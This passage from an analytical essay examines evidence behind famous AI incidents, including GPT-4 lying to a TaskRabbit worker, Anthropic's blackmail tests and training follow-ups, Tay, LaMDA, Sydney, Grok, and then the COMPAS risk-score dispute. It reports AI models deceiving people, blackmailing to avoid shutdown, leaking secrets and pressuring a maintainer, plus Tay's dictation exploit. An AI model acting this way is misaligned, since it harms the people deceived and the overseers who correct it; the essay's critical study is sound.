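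The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined in her newsletter whether GPT-4 really hired a worker and lied to him. Summerfield and colleagues cite her analysis to correct the popular version, noting that the researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The transcript confirms both points. They also wrote that nobody could tell what hints the researcher had given, because neither the prompts nor the transcript was public. They were wrong about the transcript, which ARC Evals had already released, but partly right about the prompts, whose exact wording ARC Evals withheld. The opening instructions appear only as a one-line summary.

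The claim that the model lied holds up fairly well. "No, I'm not a robot" was false, and the model's reasoning just before it makes an innocent mistake unlikely. The transcript marks the text that the researcher wrote, and none is marked at this point. The excuse is closer to the truth than it sounds, because the prompt had told GPT-4 that it could not process images. Giving the model a woman's name and a debit card also made it natural for it to keep posing as a person. A hidden line in the prompt could still have encouraged concealment, though nothing in the visible text does.

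The CAPTCHA test is good evidence that, at least once, a language model with an assigned goal and a false identity lied to a real person without any visible instruction to lie. It is no evidence that GPT-4 could have thought up or carried out the scheme alone. It also can't show how often this happens, because ARC Evals published one run and did not say how many others there were.

The AI Incident Database lists the test as incident 498 and names the worker among those harmed. Although the test was an experiment, the worker was a real person who had not agreed to take part. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* calls him "an unknowing human" and notes that the episode was not subject to the team's later guidelines, which required experimenters to stop a run before an agent dealt with anyone who had not consented.

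### Anthropic's blackmail test

Every person the AI dealt with in the third experiment was fictional, so nobody was deceived or threatened. In a study published in June 2025, Anthropic put Claude in charge of monitoring email at an invented company called Summit Bridge. Claude learned from the emails that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In the example that VentureBeat quotes, Claude threatened to send evidence of the affair to colleagues and the board unless he cancelled "the 5pm wipe".

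Anthropic then gave a text-only version of the scenario to models from several companies. Fortune (2025) reported most of the rates below, and NDTV reported the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Runs ending in blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

According to The Decoder, nobody had prompted the models to act maliciously. But the researchers had made sure that no honest course would save the AI. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, they wrote that models generally preferred ethical means and turned to harmful ones when "we closed off those ethical options". NDTV describes the choice as binary. Blackmail was Claude's only way to avoid being replaced, but as heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* points out, it could also have done nothing and let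 the company replace it.

In other tests, some models leaked confidential information to a competitor. In the most extreme variation, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. The researchers concluded that current safety training did not reliably prevent such behaviour, but wrote that they knew of no case in real use.

The engineer in the popular version comes from an earlier form of the test, which Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4. In that scenario, the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair. The engineer, like the manager in the later test, was fictional. Headlines often omit this, which makes the victim seem real. The heise article describes test runs and a fictional manager, but its headline is about why Claude "blackmailed software developers". Smith's *Anthropic Study*, an AI-generated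 news story, wrongly states in its headline that "96% of AI Models" chose blackmail. The figure is the share of runs in which one model did so.

The correct percentage is also easy to misuse, because how often a model would blackmail someone in real use depends on what share of deployments resemble the test scenario. If one in 100,000 did, a model with a 96 percent blackmail rate in the test would blackmail someone in about one deployment in 104,000, and a model with a 79 percent rate in about one in 127,000. If one in 1,000 did, both would do it about 100 times as often. The unknown share matters far more than the difference between models, and the test wasn't designed to measure it.

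### Later models

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated the cause of the blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers think that when the test gave Claude an email account and a crisis, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more when they gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories did not focus on blackmail.

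They also tried training on scenarios like the test. About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation lowered the average rate of misbehavior on three such tests only from 22 percent to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3 percent. Among released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had been trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than later models that had not been trained on such scenarios.

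The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the evaluation. The score is weakest as evidence for Haiku 4.5, which was trained on similar problems. It is better evidence for the later models, but their training text may well include accounts of this famous test, just as the training text of Moltbook's agents probably included accounts of Facebook's bots. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models trained on text collected before Anthropic published the study.

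A good score on the old test also doesn't show how a model would behave in other situations. Some of the original researchers tested newer models in different simulated workplaces for a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). Some models secretly altered their work or helped a user hide fraud. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they warn is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to 16 percent, by the method they use for their error bars.

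They state that "These are not real-world incidents", but they also cite a real one. An AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a widely used software library, after he rejected code it had submitted. They believe the agent was trying to coerce him into changing his mind. This is much closer than the Summit Bridge emails to what people imagine when they hear that an AI blackmailed an engineer. Anyone claiming that agents really do put pressure on people should cite this case, and find out what instructions the agent's owner had given it.

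### The comparison with ape language

The blackmail test is one of the main targets of Summerfield and colleagues. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its makers would not want, with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. They argue that scheming research relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms.

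The case of Nim, Herbert Terrace's chimpanzee, shows why a theory matters. One of Nim's famous "sentences" was 16 signs long, but it only repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in various orders. A researcher who hoped to find grammar could be impressed by the length. Terrace asked whether Nim had simply learned that making lots of signs brought the orange sooner. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to ask the same sort of question about AI models, and to test mundane explanations before announcing a more exciting one.

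The mundane explanation for an AI's behavior is often that it was following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them. Yet when a model is told both to finish its work at all costs and to shut down, people take the same wavering as evidence that AI resists being switched off. This is a good argument for running the dessert version as a control. It applies less well to the blackmail test, because nobody at Summit Bridge told the model to blackmail anyone.

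Their better objection to that test is that the researchers wrote the story to encourage the result. Anthropic concedes in its supplementary material that the scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor. An actor playing a gangster will agree to break a rival's knees, and this tells us nothing about how he behaves at home. Kutasov and colleagues published a very similar explanation ten months later. This explanation makes the behaviour less sinister but not safe. Unlike an actor, who knows he is on stage, a model could mistake its real job for a story and blackmail a real manager.

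The charge of relying on anecdote is fair for two of the three experiments. The CAPTCHA story comes from a single run, and nobody counted how often Facebook's bots bargained deceitfully. The blackmail study reports rates for many models but doesn't compare them with rates in less contrived situations.

Defenders of arranged tests reply that the tests are meant to show that a behavior can occur. If the worry is what an AI might do at its worst, one genuine case is enough, and waiting for the situation to arise naturally could be dangerous. Lynch and colleagues make a related argument, that a concrete example gives developers something to measure and guard against instead of an abstract worry. The insider-trading researchers had likewise claimed only that the behavior they reported was possible.

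Summerfield and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer it with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only repeated bad calls would show which. The argument works against the CAPTCHA test but is much weaker against the blackmail test, because a player who gets 96 calls out of 100 wrong, always in their own favour, is not just careless. Even then, it would matter if the organisers had arranged the match so that no honest player could win.

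They also distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Models merely capable of harm worry them less, because if the models are fully compliant, "you can tell them what to do". That was more reassuring in July 2025 than it is now, after METR found that asking a model not to cheat made no difference to how often it did. They admit that their analogy fails in one respect. Chimpanzees were not getting smarter every few months, so a researcher could spend two years on the controls without the findings going out of date, whereas a slow study of AI may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

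### What a fair retelling keeps

An arranged test measures how often a given model behaved in a certain way over a number of runs in a given situation. The result can show that a behaviour is possible, and if researchers change one feature of the test at a time, it can also help explain why the behaviour happens. It can't show how often the situation arises outside the test.

A retelling therefore has to include the conditions that make the result less surprising. The most important are who chose the goal, who thought of the method and who carried it out, because readers will otherwise credit the model with plans and skills that belonged to the researchers. It should also mention what else the model could have done, whether the people involved were real, and how many runs there were.

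Anthropic's researchers invented a company in which only blackmail could save the AI from replacement, and Claude Opus 4 threatened a fictional manager in 96 percent of text-only runs. ARC Evals told GPT-4 to hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA through an account ARC Evals had set up, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and made up a reason. Both results are still disturbing when the setup is included, but the Facebook story is not. Facebook's researchers had rewarded their bots for reaching deals, not for using English, and they changed the training when they saw the result.

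## Screenshots and transcripts from public chatbots: Tay, LaMDA and Sydney

Users of a public chatbot write the prompts and decide which replies to save. Three of the best-known chatbot stories depend on what somebody chose to save or publish. In 2016 Microsoft's Tay posted praise of Hitler on Twitter. In 2022 a Google engineer released an interview in which the company's chatbot LaMDA called itself a person. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a journalist that it wanted to be alive and that it loved him. Hardly anyone doubts that the chatbots produced these words, but people disagree about what was typed beforehand and what caused the replies.

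### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on the morning of 23 March 2016 as an experiment in "conversational understanding". The bot wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft's slogan for it was "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets."

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the attack on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay on /pol/, a section of the anonymous forum 4chan whose users like to provoke people, appeared at 11:00. For nearly six hours, users baited the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would post whatever someone typed after the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later, another user posted instructions on 4chan, with an example showing that they worked.

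Tay ran for about 16 hours before signing off just after midnight with a message about needing sleep. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that it posted more than 96,000 tweets, or roughly 100 a minute. By the next morning, Microsoft was deleting the worst of them.

On 24 March, Microsoft told reporters that Tay was a machine learning project and that "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The next day, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised, blaming a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Fortune (2016) noted that he did not elaborate on the oversight. His wording could equally describe a command that somebody forgot to remove or a learning system that Microsoft had left open to strangers. To explain what happened, PCWorld wrote that "many believe" Tay both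 parroted a dictated phrase and added it to its vocabulary.

### Did Tay learn racism from its users?

The usual account is that Tay learned to be offensive from its users. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay at first only repeated what trolls wrote but soon "learned" to offend without goading. The American standards agency NIST (2025) calls Tay "the first example of a real-world poisoning attack", meaning one that corrupts a system through its training, and states as fact that user interactions updated the bot in real time. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, which copies an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, adds that Tay later repeated the abuse unprompted to "innocent users".

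Tay could have produced an offensive tweet in three ways. It could have echoed a sentence that a user dictated, without being changed by it. It could have built a reply from text that Microsoft collected before the launch and that already contained the offensive part. Or it could have undergone a lasting change, so that what one user typed altered what it later posted to somebody else. Only a lasting change would make the usual moral of the story true, or make the attack a case of poisoning in NIST's sense.

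The evidence for echoing is strong. Reporters at The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat, so their article is more careful than its headline. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, had noticed the repeat command during the attack. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". He published only a small sample, which he admitted was not random, so nobody can check the proportion. But the command undoubtedly worked, and a bot can embarrass its owner this way without being able to learn. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, recalled that in 2015 the website Gawker had got a Coca-Cola bot, which merely retweeted messages from fans, to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*.

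It is less clear why Tay had the command at all. In a second post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that Microsoft had built part of Tay from ALICE, a free library of hand-written chatbot rules in the tradition of ELIZA. His test doesn't quite support this. When he typed "repeat after me" into a public copy of ALICE, it replied with three dots. It echoed him only when he typed "repeat this" instead. So the library had a similar feature, but not the one the trolls had used. Thomas called his conclusion an inference, and had warned in his first post that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong, but Ottenheimer then cited his posts as "scientific proof".

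Tay's best-known tweet that didn't just repeat a user's words was its reply to someone who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found a copy of the thread in Google's cache, and nobody in it had told Tay to repeat anything. He thought the sentence looked like typical output from a program that recombines phrases from a large body of text. It links Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, which often occur together, and wrongly connects them to Gervais. The Verge took the same tweet as a sign that some of what users told Tay was "sinking in". We can't tell from the tweet alone which of them was right, because the phrase could have come from either older text or what users had told Tay.

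In *TayAndYou*, Smerity found that one of Tay's admired replies was a word-for-word copy of a response someone had posted a month earlier. Tay's users can't have taught it that line, at least not after the launch. An earlier date is the right kind of evidence, but this is only one example, and the reply was witty rather than offensive. Smerity predicted that most of the notorious tweets would turn out to be near-copies of old ones, but he didn't count how many were. His claim that Tay was "toxic before human contact" therefore goes well beyond his evidence, though he may be right that Tay did no learning while it was online.

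Tay posted so many tweets that reuse of old text becomes a more plausible explanation for the offensive ones. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one reply in 1,000 would have been offensive on the day Microsoft switched Tay on. Over 96,000 tweets, that gives 96 offensive replies without any troll teaching the bot anything, and thousands of people were looking for them. Tay also contradicted itself. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and posted "i love feminism now". Such contradictions could come from a varied stock of old text, or from users who had taught the bot opposite things.

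### The evidence for lasting change

Microsoft's descriptions of Tay are the main reason to think that it learned from its users. The slogan and the statement of 24 March both suggested this, but neither made clear when the learning took place. A spokeswoman also said, in a news report that flyingpenguin quotes, that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products". This could mean that Microsoft planned to study the conversations afterwards, in which case trolls' messages on Wednesday afternoon would not have changed Tay by that evening.

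Outsiders could only guess how Tay produced its replies. The AI executive Dennis Mortensen, quoted in a news report that the AI Incident Database reprints, thought Tay probably kept adding its conversations to the text from which it drew replies. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog claimed to have worked on Tay and called it "a search engine". The two descriptions are compatible, because a search engine that adds each day's messages to its index would pass one user's abuse on to the next without any training in the usual sense. But Mortensen had not seen the system, and nobody can check who the commenter was.

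Thomas at first claimed that dictated text had a lasting effect on Tay. He wrote that the text entered Tay's language system, where it became "reusable and remixable", and that the trolls strengthened it by talking to Tay in the same terms. At 5:25 that afternoon he added that he now thought this was wrong, because he had searched and found no case in which Tay used dictated text later. He left the original paragraph above the correction, so a reader who misses the correction could still quote him for the view he gave up.

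Thomas's search does not rule out learning either. He searched after Microsoft had begun deleting the most offensive tweets, and any in which Tay repeated dictated abuse to an innocent user would have been among the first deleted. He would probably have found none whether or not such tweets had existed, so his search is only weak evidence that there were none.

Screenshots of Tay's tweets survived the deletions, but people had selected them for shock value and could easily leave out the "repeat after me" command. A screenshot of a tweet alone doesn't show whether Tay composed it or repeated a user's words. *Business Insider* reported that only some of the offensive tweets were responses to "repeat after me". Thomas objected that the screenshots in the article seemed to come from the trolls' own posts, and so could not show what had preceded the tweets. Ottenheimer advised demanding the whole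 thread for every offensive tweet, but this became impossible for most readers once Microsoft had removed the tweets.

A full log could settle whether Tay was learning from trolls or drawing on old text. One could count the offensive replies sent each hour to users who asked ordinary questions. The rate should have risen after the trolls arrived if Tay was learning from them, but stayed roughly level if it was drawing on old text. One could also pick an unusual phrase that a troll had dictated and look for it in later replies to other users. A developer whom Thomas quotes did something like this with his own chatbot, which turned racist a day or two after he activated it. He looked through the logs and traced its new anti-Asian remarks to a single abusive person. His account is a usable example of a bot learning racism from a user, though it is only a comment on a web forum.

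Microsoft published no such analysis. Prospect urged the company to put Tay back online, partly because the tweets could be valuable to researchers. Scholars studied how people had interacted with the bot, and Neff and Nagy (2016) give a total of more than 93,000 tweets, but nobody can tell from these exchanges how Tay chose its words. Users certainly got Tay to post racist abuse, mostly, it seems, by dictating it. Nobody has shown that Tay learned to be racist from them, and a developer who assumes that it did may guard the training data but overlook a forgotten command that lets users dictate posts.

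### LaMDA's edited interview

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In 2022 he and an unnamed collaborator wrote an internal document to persuade colleagues. The story spread worldwide after the *Washington Post* obtained the document, by which time Google had put Lemoine on leave.

The LaMDA transcript combines four sessions from 28 March 2022 with five from the following day, according to TweakTown, although it reads like a single conversation. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* quotes the transcript's methods section, where the two interviewers said they had reordered some exchanges because the originals meandered. They wanted the result to be "enjoyable to read" and considered it faithful to the content of the sessions.

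Lemoine and his collaborator disclosed more of their editing than most people who share chatbot screenshots. The public version, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), opens with a note that they had joined several sessions together and had edited their own prompts but never LaMDA's responses. Each altered prompt is marked "edited". The note doesn't mention the reordering, however, so people who read only the public version would not have known that an answer might have come from a different point in the conversation.

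Changing only the questions still matters, because an answer's value as evidence depends on what was asked. Near the start of the internal document, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes that "you would like more people at Google to know that you're sentient", and asks whether this is true. "Absolutely," LaMDA replies. The question strongly suggests its answer. It is also one of the edited prompts, so Lemoine's original wording may have been more or less leading. Later he tells LaMDA that the purpose of the conversation is "to convince more engineers that you are a person".

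In the most quoted passage, Lemoine asks what LaMDA is afraid of, and it describes "a very deep fear of being turned off". He then asks whether that would be something like death, and LaMDA replies that it would be exactly like death. Neither question is marked as edited, so this exchange is better evidence than most of the document. But the first question presupposes that LaMDA is afraid of something, and Lemoine brought up death before LaMDA did.

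Joining the sessions undermines the transcript more than editing the prompts does. The interviewers themselves believed that LaMDA generates personas, and that a somewhat different one emerges in each conversation. If so, nine conversations may have involved nine personas, and the LaMDA of the interview, with its meditation, loneliness and steady wish for respect, could be a character the editors assembled from matching parts. A reader can't tell how consistent the original conversations were, or whether LaMDA denied being sentient in any of them.

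Nitasha Tiku, the *Post* reporter who broke the story, asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said no and called itself a dialogue agent. Lemoine replied that she had never treated it as a person, so it had told her what it thought she wanted to hear. He may well have been right, but that would also explain the answers he got.

Even a complete and unedited transcript would be weak evidence of sentience, because LaMDA's account of itself was unreliable on matters that are much easier to check. It listed time with friends and family among its pleasures, and said that it sometimes went days without talking to anyone and began to feel lonely. Lemoine observed that it had told him about doing things an AI could not have done, such as being in a classroom. LaMDA explained that it was trying to empathise. A program that makes up experiences to get closer to people could also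 have made up a fear of being turned off. When Lemoine asked how he could know that its feelings were real, LaMDA told him to look in its code for the variables that tracked its emotions. He replied that it had billions of numerical weights and nobody knew where to look.

Google said its team had reviewed Lemoine's claims and the evidence did not support them. It added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that, as far as it knew, no one else had made such sweeping claims. Google had an interest in giving this answer, and the number of people who were unconvinced doesn't show who is right. But the public saw the results of one believer's conversations, when many other people had also talked to LaMDA.

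### What Kevin Roose typed before Sydney answered

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine and gave a limited number of testers access. Its developers had code-named the chatbot Sydney. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots of other people testing the bot's limits. On Valentine's Day he spent about two hours doing the same. The *Times* published the whole conversation of about 10,000 words, so in this case anyone can read what came before the famous lines.

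The bot wrote the line about wanting to be alive only after a good deal of prompting. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes how Roose introduced the idea of a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide and repress. A scathing commentary in Pirate Wires quotes the bot as replying at first that it did not think it had a persona, an ego or a psyche, and was "just a chat mode". Roose encouraged it to try anyway, asking what its shadow self would be like if it had one and telling it to be as unfiltered as possible. The bot then wrote that if it had a shadow self, it would think that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

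Retellings usually leave out the word "if." Roose had asked for the secret thoughts of an imaginary machine, and the bot supplied them. Almost any program trained on science fiction and good at following instructions would have answered like this, and a program with a hidden wish for freedom might have too. The answer is about equally likely in either case, so it is hardly any evidence of what the bot wanted.

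The declaration of love is harder to blame on the interviewer. In the transcript, the bot asked Roose whether he believed, trusted and liked it, and he said he did. It then offered to tell him a secret, which was that it was Sydney and was in love with him. His friendly answers may have encouraged the bot, but he had not asked it to declare its love. When he tried to change the subject, it kept returning to its love for him, and according to Fortune (2023) it told him that his spouse did not love him. The host of The Ringer's podcast called the romance "unilateral". The second half of the conversation was therefore not role-play that Roose had requested.

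Other users had trouble without asking for anything dark. Fortune reported that earlier the same week the bot had insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they corrected it. Gwern Branwen, who collected the versions of the tank story, also keeps a *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory*, which lists reports that the bot named people as its enemies and threatened them. These reports are partly independent corroboration, because different people had the conversations, but they don't show how common such behaviour was.

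### What caused Sydney's behaviour

Pirate Wires suggests that the request for a shadow self led the bot to search for stories about machines with secret motives, perhaps including recent writing about Sydney. This is possible, since the bot could search the web and use what it found, but it can't be the whole explanation. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had rattled users months before the new Bing existed. So it was hostile to some people before there was any coverage of the new Bing for it to find. Those complaints were about insults, however, and don't explain why it told a columnist it loved him.

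Microsoft offered two partial explanations the day after Roose's conversation. It wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes reflected users' tone. Both explanations fit Roose's two-hour conversation about dark desires. Soon afterwards, the company limited each conversation to five turns. But when Roose asked Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, why Bing had revealed dark desires and declared its love, Scott said he didn't know. He added that a model moves further from reality the further a user tries to lead it down a "hallucinatory path".

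Length and tone describe when the trouble occurred better than why. Other chatbots of the same period could also hold long conversations, and most did not urge users to leave their spouses. To find the cause, Microsoft would have had to rerun the conversation with one thing changed at a time, such as the bot's hidden instructions, its training or Roose's tone. If it did so, it has not published the results. The five-turn limit doesn't reveal the cause either, because it would have ended most conversations before they went wrong, whatever the cause.

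### Grok and a published explanation

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X, formerly Twitter. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The incident looked much like Tay's on the same site nine years earlier. Musk's first response also pointed to the users' role, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

On 12 July xAI published a longer account, which was far more specific than anything Microsoft released about Tay. xAI blamed an update to the code that passes instructions to the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, and said the underlying language model had not changed. For about 16 hours, the bot had been running with outdated instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. So when someone tagged Grok in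 an extremist thread, it replied in the same vein. xAI said it had identified the lines responsible by experiment and removed them.

On this account, Grok learned nothing from the users of X. It imitated their posts because it was instructed to, and stopped when the instructions changed. The behaviour was closer to Tay's echoing than to lasting change, although Grok composed its own sentences. Without the explanation, a reader who knew only the usual story of Tay would probably have concluded that X had corrupted another chatbot.

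xAI was judging its own conduct, and a few stray lines of text are a more comfortable culprit than the model or the people who trained it. Outsiders could check one part of the background, since xAI published Grok's main instructions. These showed that days before the incident the company had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that it deleted the line on the day of the posts. They could not inspect the code that xAI blamed. But because the company named the lines, other people can give them to a language model together with an extremist post, then take them away and compare the replies. If the lines made no difference, that would count heavily against the explanation. Microsoft's phrase "critical oversight" gives a sceptic nothing to test.

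### What each kind of record can establish

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of one reply | that the program produced the words, if the picture is genuine | whether a user dictated or requested them |
| Edited transcript | that the replies occurred, if the editors are honest | the original questions, their order and the discarded answers |
| Full transcript | what the user typed before each reply | why the program replied as it did, and how often it would do so again |
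| Developer's explanation | the cause, if it is specific and somebody has tested it | whether the developer has left out less flattering causes |

The best record depends on the claim, so the order of the rows is not a simple ranking from worst to best. Roose's transcript shows that a chatbot can declare love to a user who didn't ask for it, and is better evidence of this than any statement from Microsoft. But the few lines of instructions that xAI quoted are more useful for finding out why Grok praised Hitler than ten thousand words of its posts would be.

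A screenshot is much better evidence when other people can open the thread it came from. The Gervais tweet is stronger evidence than most of Tay's output because Thomas could confirm from the thread that nobody had dictated it. Without the thread, even who wrote the text may be in doubt, as the fake Moltbook screenshots showed.

Even a full transcript can leave out some of the text a bot was responding to. Roose's doesn't show the instructions Microsoft had written for the bot, or any web pages it may have looked up. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompts might have produced an unremarkable conversation another time. Someone with access to the same version could have repeated Roose's prompts a hundred times and counted how often the bot declared its love. Microsoft has since replaced that version, so the public can no longer find out whether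 the behaviour Roose saw was typical or rare.

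## A public dataset with a disputed meaning: the COMPAS risk score

Anyone can count how often the COMPAS risk score was wrong in Broward County, Florida, because the American news organisation ProPublica released the data from its 2016 investigation of the score. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that the same data showed the software was fair. The two sides accepted nearly all the same counts but disagreed about which ones measure fairness.

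### How Broward County used the score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates people from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, using 137 questions answered either by defendants or from criminal records. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), a set of Cambridge lecture notes, quotes Northpointe's guide, which lists the factors in the general score as criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

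Most defendants in Broward County answered the questionnaire when they were booked into jail, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), the technical article that accompanied ProPublica's story. Judges could consult the scores when deciding whether to release someone before trial and how high to set bond. Tim Brennan, the statistics professor who co-founded Northpointe, had not meant the software for courtrooms. "I wanted to stay away from the courts," he testified in a Wisconsin defendant's appeal.

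It is unclear how much the scores affected anyone's freedom. A Broward judge named Hurley told ProPublica that he hadn't relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. People with higher scores tended to spend slightly longer in jail before trial, but ProPublica pointed out that they may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond.

A better test compares people on either side of a cutoff. COMPAS labels a score of 4 as low risk and a score of 5 as medium risk, although people with these scores hardly differ. If time in jail jumps between 4 and 5, the label is the likely cause. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) mentions a 2018 working paper by Cowgill that looked for such jumps in ProPublica's data and found a non-trivial effect. So the scores probably influenced some decisions.

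### Two defendants and 7,214

ProPublica used public records requests to obtain the scores of people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. It then searched court and jail records through March 2016 for new arrests. Its main analysis covers 7,214 people and counts someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. ProPublica chose two years because Northpointe wrote in its guide that the score was meant to predict offences over that period.

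The story is better known for its pairs of defendants. Brisha Borden, a Black teenager, and a friend took a child's bike and scooter. Borden had four juvenile misdemeanours on her record, and COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, a middle-aged white man arrested for a similar petty theft, had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third, and COMPAS gave him a 3. ProPublica reported that Borden had not reoffended, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

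Age may explain part of the difference, because young people reoffend more often and the score takes age into account. Prater's score of 3 is still surprising. Barenstein notes that other researchers found similar cases in the data, in which people with many earlier offences had low scores. Without the formula, outsiders can't tell whether such scores come from the way COMPAS weighs its questions or from mistakes in the answers.

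The pair would be weak evidence of racial bias even if both scores were correct, because ProPublica could choose the two from thousands of people. These are the counts for the two largest groups, which Barenstein reproduces from ProPublica's file.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Labelled low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
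| Labelled high risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Labelled high risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

To make a pair like Borden and Prater, a reporter needs a Black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly labelled high risk and a white defendant whom it wrongly labelled low risk. The dataset contains 805 × 461 = 371,105 such pairs, before matching them by offence. It also contains 349 × 532 = 185,668 pairs with the races reversed, so a reporter who wanted to show that COMPAS was biased against white people could have found plenty of examples. The full table is needed to show that the errors fell more heavily on Black defendants.

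In the table, ProPublica counted everyone who scored 5 or more as "high risk", including people COMPAS labeled medium risk. Of the 3,317 people in the file with such scores, 1,914 had the medium label. Writers who say COMPAS wrongly labeled people high risk are therefore often describing people it labeled medium risk.

ProPublica's main finding was that COMPAS overestimated the risk posed by Black defendants more often than that posed by white defendants, and underestimated the risk posed by white defendants more often. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had been labelled high risk (the false positive rate). Among people who did reoffend, 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants had been labelled low risk (the false negative rate).

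### The replies

Northpointe's researchers responded within two months. They judged COMPAS by predictive parity, which holds when people labelled high risk reoffend at the same rate in each group. In ProPublica's data, 63 percent of the Black defendants labelled high risk reoffended, compared with 59 percent of the white defendants. By this measure the label was, if anything, slightly too harsh on white defendants. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy, which was similar for the two groups. Calculated from the counts in the table, it was 64 percent for Black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants.

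The argument for predictive parity is that a judge should be able to interpret a score without knowing the defendant's race. If a high-risk label meant a 70 percent chance of reoffending for one group and 40 percent for another, a judge who treated the label the same way for everyone would treat people with different risks alike.

Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, who had no part in designing COMPAS, defended it in a reply later in 2016. They looked at the whole scale instead of a single cutoff and found that a given score corresponded to roughly the same reoffending rate in both groups. They also objected that the score may have been intended for decisions about probation, not for people awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County but a weak one of ProPublica, because ProPublica tested the score on people the county had scored.

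These replies make new arguments about ProPublica's data but add no independent evidence. Any error in the data file would therefore affect both sides, and the file does contain a large one.

### Why both sides' figures can be right

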